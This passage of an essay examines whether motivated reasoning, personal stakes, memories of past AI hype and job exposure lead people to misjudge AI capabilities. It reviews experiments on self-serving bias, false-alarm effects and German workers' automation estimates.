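To test whether stakes affect beliefs, researchers need people whose stakes differ only by chance. For example, lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean toward their side, but lawyers choose which side to work for, as Spamann (2024) points out, so some may have joined the side they already thought was right. Comparing employees of AI companies with other people has the same problem, since people who believe in AI are more likely to apply for those jobs.

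Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, avoided it by assigning sides at random. They put 98 business students into pairs. One student in each pair played a plaintiff who had been in a motorcycle accident, and the other played the defendant, whom the plaintiff was suing for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages about the case and knew that the other had read them too. Each then guessed how much a judge with the same papers had awarded, and could earn money or course credit for a close guess. The pair then had half an hour to settle, and each student lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes they took. If they failed to settle, the judge's award of $30,560 would apply.

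In the 26 pairs that got no further instructions, plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 more than defendants, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, both students first had to list the weaknesses of their own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676 on average, which could be due to chance in a group of that size, and 4% of pairs failed to settle. So students could see the weaknesses in their case when asked to, but didn't give them enough weight otherwise.

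In earlier research, Babcock and colleagues had found that warning people about the bias didn't help. People who knew about it expected their opponent to have it but thought they were immune. People who disagree about AI may make the same mistake when they accuse each other of motivated reasoning.

There is also some evidence from real disputes. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which also found self-serving judgments of fairness. However, the negotiators were not randomly assigned to their sides.

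Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, replicated a 1995 version of the experiment, which compared people who learned their role before reading the case with people who learned it afterwards. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis of the old and new data combined favoured no effect at all. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful because the difference was in the same direction as in the original. That seems generous, and at the very least the original experiment probably exaggerated the effect.

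Randomly assigning roles also doesn't prove that wishing caused the bias. Students who expect to argue for a plaintiff have a practical reason to think about the plaintiff's best arguments, which may then come to mind more easily. The economist John Conlon describes how rehearsing information can bias what people later remember and believe, even if they have no wish to believe it.

Engelmann and colleagues designed experiments in which participants had nothing to argue about and nothing to gain from a wrong answer. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam watched a striped pattern flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. The answer had no effect on the shock, so participants did best by reporting what they saw. They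 were right 72.3% of the time when the pattern was harmless but 68.6% when it signaled a possible shock, apparently because some of them saw the less frightening pattern instead.

Three more experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and varied the task. The last column shows how much less accurate people were when the correct answer was the threatening one.

| Task | Threat | Participants | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
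|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a briefly flashed tilt | Electric shock | 60 | 4.1 |
| Judging a briefly flashed tilt | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 221 | 16.5 |
| Judging the overall tilt of eight patterns | Loss of £1 | 426 | 4.3 |
| Judging whether more dots were red or blue | Loss of £1 | 407 | 8.5 |

On average, people were right 78.1% of the time about harmless patterns and 69.8% about threatening ones. In all four experiments, the difference was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart, as the model predicts.

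The model's predictions about stakes held up less well. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made participants report more anxiety, but their bias grew by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 10 pence to £8 barely changed the bias, which was 16.6 points with the small reward and 17.0 with the large one. Having something to lose seems to matter, but these experiments give little support to the idea that people with more to lose are more biased. We therefore can't assume that the workers most threatened by AI will underestimate it most.

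Larger rewards did reduce the bias in the dot task, where participants had up to 40 seconds and could even count the dots. The bias fell among those who worked harder and became more accurate. Paying people to be right therefore helps when effort can make the evidence clearer, but does little when they have to judge from a glimpse. Whether it would help with opinions about AI could depend on whether the person can try the system or has only read about it.

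A fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared the threat of losing money with the chance of winning some. People facing losses again leaned toward the comfortable answer, but people hoping for gains were slightly pessimistic, which confirms that the sign of A can change with the situation. This may also explain why earlier laboratory studies, which had mostly offered gains, found so little wishful thinking. One of them found it in only one of three tasks.

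Most participants showed some wishful thinking, but some showed the reverse, and a participant's bias in one half of the rounds correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half. Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of the effect varied too much with the setting to predict particular cases outside the laboratory. Beliefs about AI also differ from these judgments because people form them over months or years and discuss them with others.

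### Group identity and clever people

The way others will react to an opinion can give a person a motive to hold or reject it. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, points out that one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate but may lose that person friends. He uses the term identity-protective cognition for the tendency to judge evidence in ways that protect a person's standing in their group. Some online communities treat people as outsiders for admitting that a chatbot was useful, and others do so for doubting AI. If Kahan is right, members of both kinds of community would judge new evidence partly by how their friends would react, even if their jobs were safe.

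Kahan and three colleagues tested the idea by giving more than 1,100 American adults a problem that tempts people into a hasty answer. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of those who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but the cream can seem to work because 223 is much larger than 107. Participants who were good with numbers usually avoided this mistake.

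Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. These participants were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan concluded that they used their skill selectively, checking the hasty answer only when they disliked it. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning*, he explains that goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some research has found motivated reasoning in expert scientists.

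A popular version of this finding now appears in arguments about AI. Ynet's *Why even the smartest minds are in denial about AI*, an opinion piece by Keren Shahar, claims without naming a study that the smarter people are, the better they become at dismissing facts that threaten their worldview. Shahar, who teaches people to use generative AI, describes a chief executive who called it a toy because it had written nonsense for him the day before. She attributes his view to denial but gives no reason to think that the text wasn't nonsense.

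Later research has mostly failed to support the idea that intelligence makes motivated reasoning worse. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out that experiments like Kahan's can't separate the effect of political identity from the effect of prior beliefs, because liberals and conservatives already believe different things about handguns. In three studies published in 2021, they measured and controlled for prior beliefs. Political identity still affected how people judged evidence, but the effect was no larger among more sophisticated thinkers. Sophistication did seem to strengthen the effect of prior beliefs. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans.

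Pennycook and Rand think that many false beliefs come from too little reasoning. In *Why Do People Fall for Fake News* (2022), they note that people who think more analytically are less superstitious and less likely to believe conspiracy theories, and suggest that laziness explains more than rationalisation does. There is also evidence that people pay less attention to their own side than Kahan's theory might imply. In an experiment described in *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media*, Democrats and Republicans read true or false articles attributed to CNN, Fox News or no outlet, and didn't judge them blindly by their source.

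The most recent of these studies, *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), reports a more mixed result. People with higher cognitive ability were better overall at telling true news from false, including news that contradicted their own position, but on some topics higher ability increased motivated judgment. People showed more motivated judgment on complex topics than on simple ones, and overconfident people responded less to new information. The future of AI is a very complex topic, so clever people may be more prone to rationalise about it than about simpler topics, though a doubter's intelligence is not by itself evidence that they are rationalising.

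### Separating motives from prior beliefs

The objection Tappin and his colleagues made to Kahan's experiment is much older than the experiment. According to Kunda, critics in the 1970s argued that every study presented as evidence of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. People might draw flattering conclusions about themselves simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible.

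A small calculation shows how much difference prior beliefs can make. Suppose Clara thinks there is an 80% chance that a certain AI system can do a company's accounts, and Dev thinks there is a 10% chance. Both read on a website that it can. They know nothing about the website, and give it a 50% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it is worthless, and would have said yes or no at random. If p is a reader's prior belief that the system can do the accounts, a reliable website would have said yes with probability p and a worthless one with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then makes the chance that the website is reliable

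p / (p + 0.5)

This is about 62% for Clara and about 17% for Dev. They read the same sentence and neither cares what the answer is, but Clara now trusts the website more and Dev trusts it much less. Someone who watched Dev dismiss the report might easily call him defensive.

Scientists do something similar when they look for mistakes in an experiment that contradicted their hypothesis but not in one that confirmed it. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* describes this habit and says it is debatable whether the habit is irrational, although it helps bad theories survive. An unexpected result is more likely to be a mistake, so whether someone has scrutinized it too much depends on how good their reasons were for expecting something else.

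One solution is to tell people exactly how reliable the evidence is, so that researchers can calculate how much those people should change their minds. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues did this with 656 students, who took an intelligence test and then received feedback that was wrong a known share of the time. The students gave more weight to good news than to bad, as the motivated account predicts, but they changed their minds too little in response to both. Both tendencies were weaker when the feedback was not about the students' own ability.

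The students responded weakly even to good news. A wish to protect their self-image can't explain that, so some of their sluggishness must have another cause. If people generally respond too little to evidence, someone who barely changes their mind after an impressive AI result may have no particular feelings about AI. To identify a motive, researchers have to show that the person responds less to unwelcome news than to equally informative welcome news. Engelmann and colleagues also note that follow-up studies of whether people favour good news about themselves have had mixed results.

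Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, removed the influence of prior beliefs. He asked people factual questions on political subjects and had them give their median guess, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then told them that the true answer was above or below their guess, and they judged how likely the source was to be truthful. By their own account, both messages were equally likely. Their p in the formula is therefore 0.5, so either message should leave their estimate of the chance that the source is truthful at 50%, whether their original guess was high or low.

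Someone who trusts the source more when its message suits their politics must therefore be doing something other than applying their prior beliefs. Thaler found this pattern on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. This is strong evidence of politically motivated reasoning, and it doesn't depend on guessing what a reasonable person would have believed beforehand.

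Thaler's seven subjects don't include AI, but his method would suit it well. Researchers could ask translators and nurses for their median guess at how many errors the best AI system makes in a page of translation, then tell each person, at random, that the true number is higher or lower than their guess. If translators trusted the source more when it reported a higher number, and nurses didn't, the translators' work would be a likely reason, although people choose their occupations and translators may differ from nurses in other ways. Researchers could also assign a stake at random by giving some participants a bonus that shrinks if an AI system does well on a test. That would show whether a small sum of money affects people's judgment of AI, but it would reveal less about someone who has spent twenty years becoming good at a job.

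Neither method has yet produced a well-known result on what people believe about AI's capabilities. Researchers have studied workers' beliefs about AI, but they can't randomly assign people to careers.

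## How memories of earlier AI booms lead people to discount new claims

In the example of Clara and Dev, Dev distrusted a report about an AI accounting system because he already thought it unlikely to be true. Many people in technology start out doubting such claims because they have seen confident predictions about AI fail. Discounting a claim means giving it less weight because earlier claims of its kind, or from the same source, proved false. People can do this without fear or wounded pride, and it is often sensible, but it can also keep them from changing their minds when the evidence warrants it.

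Memories of earlier AI booms may explain some of the errors that career stakes can't. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament, recalled that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. In his account, accurate memories of the past led people to a wrong conclusion, though this is only one participant's recollection.

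### The predictions people remember

Some of the boldest early predictions came from the founders of the field. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected in 1967 that researchers would solve most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. An anonymous website, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), lists these forecasts and many later ones.

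Governments funded research in the hope of quick results. In 1954 a computer translated 49 hand-picked Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of only 250 words, and newspapers wrote about a robot brain. In 1966 a US government committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The government had spent about $20 million on it and then stopped funding it. In Britain, Sir James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI had failed to reach its "grandiose objectives". He argued that many of its methods worked only on toy problems, because the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively as problems become realistic. After his report, AI research survived at only a few British universities.

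The next boom, in the 1980s, was about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them, XCON, saved the computer maker Digital Equipment an estimated $40 million in six years, and by 1985 companies were spending more than a billion dollars on AI. At a 1984 meeting of AI researchers, Roger Schank and other veterans of the 1970s warned that the enthusiasm was out of control. They feared that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press, and that funders would then withdraw and serious research would end. They called this an AI winter, by analogy with nuclear winter, and the term came to mean any period of reduced funding and interest after inflated expectations fail. The market for the specialised computers that ran much AI software collapsed in 1987. Expert systems proved expensive to maintain, and they made grotesque mistakes when given unusual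 inputs.

Younger people can remember more recent disappointments. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless-car programme, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence at 16. By 2020 the programme, now called Waymo, offered driverless rides only in parts of Phoenix.

The best-known recent failed prediction came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. In 2016 he told an audience that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist quoted by Fortune (2026), and there is a large shortage of them.

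Hinton explained his mistake in a June 2026 Big Technology interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He had overlooked that demand for health care is elastic, so when AI makes it cheaper to read a scan, hospitals order more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student whose post involved only reading scans, whereas most radiologists do other things too, such as discussing treatment with people. Hinton says he was "way early", but he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

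### How much an announcement should count

Suppose Ruth, who has worked in computing since the 1980s, hears that AI enthusiasts have announced a breakthrough. Before the announcement, she would have put the chance that such a breakthrough was real at 10%. From experience, she thinks enthusiasts would have a 90% chance of announcing it if it were real and a 60% chance if it weren't.

In 1,000 such cases, the breakthrough would be real in 100, and enthusiasts would announce 90 of those. They would also announce 540 of the 900 that aren't real. Ruth would therefore hear 630 announcements, of which 90 are true, so an announcement should raise her estimate from 10% to only about 14%. The increase is small because enthusiasts are only 1.5 times as likely to announce a real breakthrough as a false one (a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6). Her response follows from her experience, though an enthusiast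 might find it maddening.

Now suppose that independent researchers test the system. It would pass with probability 0.8 if the breakthrough were real and 0.05 if it weren't, so 72 of the 90 true announcements would lead to a pass, as would 27 of the 540 false ones. If the system passes, Ruth should raise her estimate to 72 out of 99, or about 73%. The enthusiasts' record doesn't affect this step because they didn't run the test.

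If Ruth instead treats the result as one more announcement, she uses a likelihood ratio of 1.5 when it should be 16, and her estimate rises only to 20%. She may feel that she has kept an open mind, since her estimate moved in the right direction. But she is resisting the claim in the sense defined at the start, even if she doesn't want it to be false.

An announcement is much weaker evidence than the test. Ruth would need about eight announcements to reach the same 73%, each from someone who had independently concluded that the breakthrough was real. Enthusiasts who repeat one another add almost no evidence. With these numbers, their silence would be stronger evidence than their excitement. They would fail to mention a real breakthrough only one time in ten, so hearing nothing should lower her estimate from 10% to about 3%.

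Ruth can also have good reason to doubt the test. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the questions leaked to the system's developers, and that any system whose developers had seen them would have an 80% chance of passing. A false breakthrough would then have a 27.5% chance of passing instead of 5%, and her estimate should rise to about 33%. That is much lower than 73%, but the difference depends on a specific suspicion that the testers could investigate. If they showed that nothing had leaked, Ruth would have to raise her estimate to 73%.

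### When discounting goes wrong

Ruth's figure of 0.6 depends on which past cases she counts (her reference class). Hinton predicted that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists, a claim about capability, and that hospitals would soon have little need to train more radiologists, a claim about impact. The impact claim was badly wrong. On capability, Knowable Magazine credits him with foreseeing that radiologists would work with software that matches or exceeds their performance. Eight years after the forecast, a physician wrote in The New Republic that deep learning couldn't do what a radiologist does. But a radiologist's job includes more than reading scans, and Hinton now says much the same. His mistake is a good reason to discount the next prediction that AI will make a profession unnecessary, but a weak reason to doubt that a model has passed a mathematics test.

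People also lose information when they remember only that a prediction failed. A computer did become world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Someone who remembers their prediction only as wrong might conclude that such things never happen, when the better lesson is that they happen later than enthusiasts expect. The length of the delay varies by source. In Benjamin Todd's comparison, adding a year to the AI company leaders' short-range promises would have covered most of it.

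The Archive shows how a collection of failures can mislead even when its quotations are real. It sorts predictions into those that proved false and those still open, with no category for those that came true, so readers can't use it to work out how often AI forecasts fail. The compiler also chose some of the deadlines. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that people could probably automate any mental task that takes under a second of thought "either now or in the near future", and the Archive counts this as having failed in 2021. Its version of Hinton's forecast omits a qualification that The New Republic includes, "It might be 10 years". The forecast about jobs would have failed even with ten years allowed, but omitting those words makes him sound more confident.

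The AI winters are a doubtful basis for judging claims about capability, because they were mainly collapses of funding and reputation. The historian Thomas Haigh argues that the broad AI winter people now place in the 1970s never happened. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst of the winter. The cuts hit the largest laboratories, whose members later told much of the story. A new winter could likewise ruin investors while AI systems kept improving.

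Ruth stays at 20% because she mistakenly treats a checkable result as a promise. Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case, since a false proof has far less than a 5% chance of passing a sound checker. Someone who rejected the Riemann proof because AI companies exaggerate would be discounting the output of a program that those companies don't control. Demonstrations deserve more suspicion. In 1954 the organisers chose the sentences for what looked like a test of machine translation, and the machine might have failed on one they hadn't chosen.

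Ruth should also update her discount as the enthusiasts' record changes. Suppose her figure of 0.6 came from ten occasions without a breakthrough, on six of which enthusiasts announced one anyway. If they make only one false announcement on the next ten such occasions, the total is seven out of twenty, or 0.35, and the same kind of announcement should now raise her estimate from 10% to about 22%. If their record gets worse, she should believe them even less. Few people keep count like this, and vivid failures are easier to recall than routine successes.

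On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050, and he has reviewed them every year since. He explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) that he did so because of the "immense amount of hype" at the time, which had people expecting truck drivers' jobs to vanish. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), he warned in his January 2024 review that another AI winter might be just around the corner, but investment rose instead. His latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), has sections on what he nearly got wrong and what surprised him. Publishing such a list lets a sceptic and his readers see when he is discounting new claims too heavily.

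### Research on false alarms

In Aesop's fable, villagers stop responding to a boy who keeps falsely crying "wolf." Researchers have looked for the same effect in people who receive weather warnings, which are useful to study because everyone finds out whether the danger came.

The share of alarms that prove false doesn't show how seriously to take the next one. That depends on how often the alarm sounds when there is nothing to report. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) notes that 74% of American tornado warnings over the previous five years had been false. These warnings are still very informative. If the chance of a tornado in some area were one in 10,000 before a warning and 26% after it, the warning would have multiplied the odds by about 3,500. The announcements that Ruth hears are false 86% of the time, which isn't much worse,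 yet they multiply her odds by only 1.5.

Older studies of hurricanes, tornadoes and floods mostly found that false alarms didn't change how people responded. But Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates and, according to Trainor and colleagues, linked high rates to 29–40% more deaths and injuries. Trainor and colleagues surveyed people soon after severe storms and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Yet about 65% of respondents thought false alarms were rare or unknown in their area, and how common they believed them to be didn't predict whether they protected themselves. It is hard to see how people could be reacting to false alarms they hadn't noticed, and the researchers urge caution about the result.

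*Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a larger study, soon contradicted it. Four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States showed no relationship between a county's false-alarm rate and whether its residents took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were even slightly more inclined to act. All these studies compare places that differ in other ways, such as how often tornadoes strike and how people live, so none can isolate the effect of false alarms.

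*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) avoided this problem with an online experiment on 2,000 people in Britain. Participants played ten "seasons". In each one they received 500 points and a forecast of the probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or higher. They then stated how many points they would pay for protection. The researchers randomly gave some participants accurate forecasts and others forecasts that exaggerated the risk. A little over a quarter of the warnings were false alarms in the first group, and more than half were in the second. In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast.

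In that last season, people who had experienced more false alarms offered an average of 305 points for protection after a warning, compared with 330 among those who had received accurate forecasts. This cry-wolf effect was real but small, at a fifth of a standard deviation. The probability stated in the forecast mattered much more. Even people with a history of false alarms offered more when the stated probability was higher, so they had become less responsive to warnings but did not ignore them.

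The effect also lasted. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced people's offers about as much as false alarms in the three most recent seasons, and Hembach-Stunden and colleagues conclude that people who lose trust in a warning don't regain it. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the forecasts stayed equally bad for nine seasons, and someone judging a source that never changes should count old errors as heavily as new ones. They cite an earlier experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people who saw large errors at first still distrusted the forecasts after they improved. That is closer to the situation of someone who learned to distrust AI forecasts in 1987 or 2016.

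Some participants instead received forecasts that understated the risk and often missed extreme weather. They paid more for protection afterwards, whether or not they received a warning, and recent misses affected them more than early ones. Forecasters who underestimated AI between 2022 and 2025 had a similar experience. If they react the same way, they may now respond more strongly to claims of rapid progress than people who never made a forecast, and they could overcorrect.

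Telling people the odds seems to help more than reducing false alarms. *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (Insurance Journal, 2015) describes an experiment on freezing weather in which people who saw more false alarms trusted the warnings less and made worse decisions. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved compliance and decisions more than lowering the false-alarm rate did. Likewise, an AI forecaster who gives a 30% chance of some achievement by 2028 loses less credibility if it doesn't happen than one who calls it obvious.

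False alarms generally don't stop people from responding well as long as people understand why the authorities issued the warning, according to Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*. They discuss an evacuation in Wellington, New Zealand, where huge waves arrived but did little damage. When people distrust the authorities, however, they may treat a cautious warning as evidence of incompetence or overreach. Eaves and colleagues think "institutional trust fatigue" describes this better than warning fatigue.

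Distrust of AI companies may work in a similar way, though the comparison has limits. Unlike a weather service, an AI company profits from its own announcements, so people should discount them more than weather warnings. They also have less reason to correct the discount when it becomes too large, because wrongly dismissing a claim about AI may not harm them for years, whereas ignoring a tornado warning could kill them.

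### How hype damages reputations

Researchers who worked through an AI winter remember the failed predictions, and some also remember losing grants, colleagues or the ability to describe their work honestly. The sociology of expectations, a branch of research on science and technology, studies how promises change people's behaviour before anyone knows whether the promises will be kept. A promise brings in money and recruits, and it commits whoever made it to a result. If the result doesn't come, funders may punish the whole field, including researchers who made no promises.

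The roboticist Hans Moravec described how overpromising grew in American AI. Researchers had promised too much in their first proposals to DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. They then felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. By his account, a modest proposal would have looked less ambitious than a researcher's own earlier work, so promises could grow without anyone committing fraud.

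DARPA hoped for a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands, and believed researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had promised one. The researchers delivered a program that understood English only if the speaker used words in a particular order. In 1974 DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. Moravec recalled that people at DARPA talked of teaching some researchers "a lesson".

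In 2005, The New York Times reported that at AI's low point some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of seeming "wild-eyed dreamers". Many researchers called their work machine learning, informatics or knowledge-based systems, partly because they considered it a different subject and partly because the new names helped them raise money.

People stopped calling successful work AI, which distorted the record that later sceptics relied on. Ideas from the Carnegie Mellon project went into commercial speech recognition, a $4 billion market by 2001. A DARPA-funded military planning program saved billions of dollars in the 1991 Gulf War, enough to repay the agency's entire spending on AI. People seldom credited these successes to AI, but they still called the failures AI. Brooks, who is now known for deflating hype, complained in the 2000s about the "stupid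 myth" that AI had failed when it was all around. Anyone who judges the field only by the work that people called AI will overestimate how often it failed.

A field's damaged reputation also gives its researchers a reason to be cautious in public, whatever they believe in private. Colleagues are more likely to remember a predicted breakthrough that never came than one that experts failed to predict. Researchers who have seen a field punished for overpromising may therefore give late dates for future breakthroughs simply because those dates are safer. Their discounting of new claims then reflects their interest in appearing cautious as well as the evidence.

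Failed forecasts also hurt people outside the field. The physician in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's, and some hospitals now have imaging backlogs of months. An opinion piece in Townhall argues that if Hinton could be so wrong about a field close to his own, politicians and activists who want to regulate AI have even less reason for confidence. That is a fair warning about forecasts of mass unemployment. But rules about, say, the security of AI systems may depend on what those systems can do today, and Hinton's forecast about hospital jobs is little evidence of that.

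### Whether age and experience predict resistance

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If he was right, and if rapid AI progress is such a truth, we would expect the people who remember the most AI winters to be the last to accept it.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) notes that studies from 1978, 1991 and 1995 found little support for the claim that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. The paper suggests that any scientist would lose too much by ignoring a scientific revolution once it arrives. Established scientists might have more influence over ordinary research, where no single discovery settles the argument.

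To test this, they identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They divided each scientist's recent work into narrow subfields, 3,076 in all, and compared these with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison subfields, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years the extra papers had made up for the missing ones. Most of the new authors came from other fields. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

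Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field, and apparently not because the stars controlled grants or journals. The stars' former collaborators did sometimes act as gatekeepers, and fewer newcomers entered subfields where those collaborators had influence over funding or publication.

So eminent scientists can hold a field back, but these results don't show that they do it by refusing to believe evidence. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants but didn't measure what those scientists thought of new ideas. They also warn against applying their findings to sciences organised differently from biomedicine. AI is one of those, since a few companies now build the leading systems, and a famous professor's disapproval would be unlikely to stop them.

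One could test this directly by showing researchers of different ages the same new result and measuring how much each changed their estimate of AI progress. But the effect of having seen more predictions fail would be hard to separate from other effects of age. Older researchers also have more professional standing to protect, fewer working years left to lose, and perhaps less practice with the latest tools. Surveys of people who have worked in AI for decades would also miss many of those most disappointed by the AI winters, who will have left the field. The remaining respondents would be people who were unusually willing to bet on the technology.

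Veterans have reached different conclusions. Hinton kept working on neural networks while they were out of fashion, and later predicted too much too soon. Brooks remains wary. Donald Knuth, perhaps the most respected living computer scientist, changed his mind late in life. In April 2023 he had given ChatGPT 20 questions and caught it inventing the chapter structure of a novel. cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai* quotes his earlier verdict that such research was "studying the task of how to fake it".

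Less than three years later, Anthropic's model Claude solved a problem about paths through networks that Knuth, then 88, had been working on for several weeks. In *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026), he called the result a "dramatic advance" in automatic deduction and creative problem solving, and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". According to cusy, the model needed restarts and reminders, and at one point seemed to get stuck. But Knuth knew how hard the problem was and could follow the solution himself, so he could judge the result without relying on anyone's announcement.

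## How having an automatable job affects judgments of AI

Knuth was long retired when AI solved his problem, so changing his mind about AI cost him no income. Most people who hear about such results still need their jobs. Researchers measure a job's exposure to automation as the share of its tasks that machines could do. There are two opposing predictions about how exposure affects workers' beliefs about AI.

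One view is that people whose jobs AI could automate underestimate it because the truth is unwelcome. Another is that they rate its abilities more highly than other people do, either because they fear it or because they have watched it do their work. The simple model of belief described earlier is consistent with both views, since dread lowers a person's estimate of AI and a habit of expecting the worst raises it.

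The same answers can also seem to support both predictions. Suppose a clerk thinks machines could do 30% of her job when they could really do 75%, and a gardener thinks they could do 20% of his when they could really do 25%. These numbers, which are almost exactly those found in a German survey, fit the second prediction because the clerk's estimate is higher than the gardener's. They also fit the first because her estimate is much further below the truth.

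### German workers and their own occupations

For *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023), Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner surveyed 3,012 employed people in Germany in May and June 2022. Each person chose their occupation from a list of more than 4,000 and guessed what percentage of its core activities machines could do. The researchers compared these guesses with scores from the Job-Futuromat, a database from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. An occupation's score is the percentage of its core tasks that experts judge a computer or computer-controlled machine could already do without human help.

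Of the workers, 67.5% guessed too low, 21.4% guessed too high, and the rest came within five percentage points of the score. In occupations that scored at least 50%, the median guess was 30% and the median score was 75%. In the other occupations, the median guess was 20% and the median score 25%.

The workers with the most to fear therefore made the largest errors, a pattern that either the first prediction or simple ignorance could explain. If every worker in Germany guessed 25%, an administrative employee, whose occupation scores 100%, would be 75 points too low, while a social worker, whose occupation scores zero, would be 25 points too high. Exposed workers would make the worst underestimates even if the answer didn't bother them. The real guesses were nearly as uninformed, with a correlation of only 0.2 with the official scores.

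Lergetporer and colleagues then told a randomly chosen group the official score for their occupation, and asked everyone how much of their own job could be done by machines. Among workers in exposed occupations, the average answer was 30.3% for those who hadn't seen the score and 12.9 percentage points higher for those who had. Seeing the score also made exposed workers more worried about their professional future, by about 16% of a standard deviation, and raised their stated chance of taking further training by 4.6 points.

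People determined not to know would probably not have reacted like this to one sentence in an online survey. Exposed workers were also less confident in their initial guesses (4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.6 for the others), which fits ignorance better than denial. The informed workers' answers still stayed far below the official scores. Part of that gap is reasonable, because the second question was about the person's own job, and people in the same occupation do different tasks. Wishful thinking could explain some of the rest.

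One way to look for motivated reasoning would be to compare workers' judgments of their own jobs with the judgments of people in other occupations. If nurses thought machines could do half of a clerk's work and clerks thought machines could do a third, the clerks' estimate might be lower because they don't want their jobs to be automatable. But the clerks might also know something about clerical work that the nurses don't.

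The official scores are also estimates and could be wrong. They reflect the technology of 2019 and assume that workers spend equal time on every core task. Other methods give very different results. For the United States, one group of researchers calculated that about 9% of workers had jobs with an automation risk above 70%, while another, which judged whole occupations instead of individual jobs, put 47% of jobs at risk. Occupations with high Job-Futuromat scores do tend to have slower employment growth, which supports the scores, but a worker who disagrees with them is not necessarily mistaken. The survey also took place about half a year before ChatGPT appeared, so it shows more about people's beliefs about computers and machinery in general than about today's AI.

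### Tax advisors, their clerks and themselves

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, asked people to judge their own occupation and their employees' occupations. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they wrote to more than 80,000 addresses from Germany's official register of tax advisors and received 1,736 usable responses. Of the respondents, 98% were tax advisors and three-quarters were self-employed. The median firm had nine employees.

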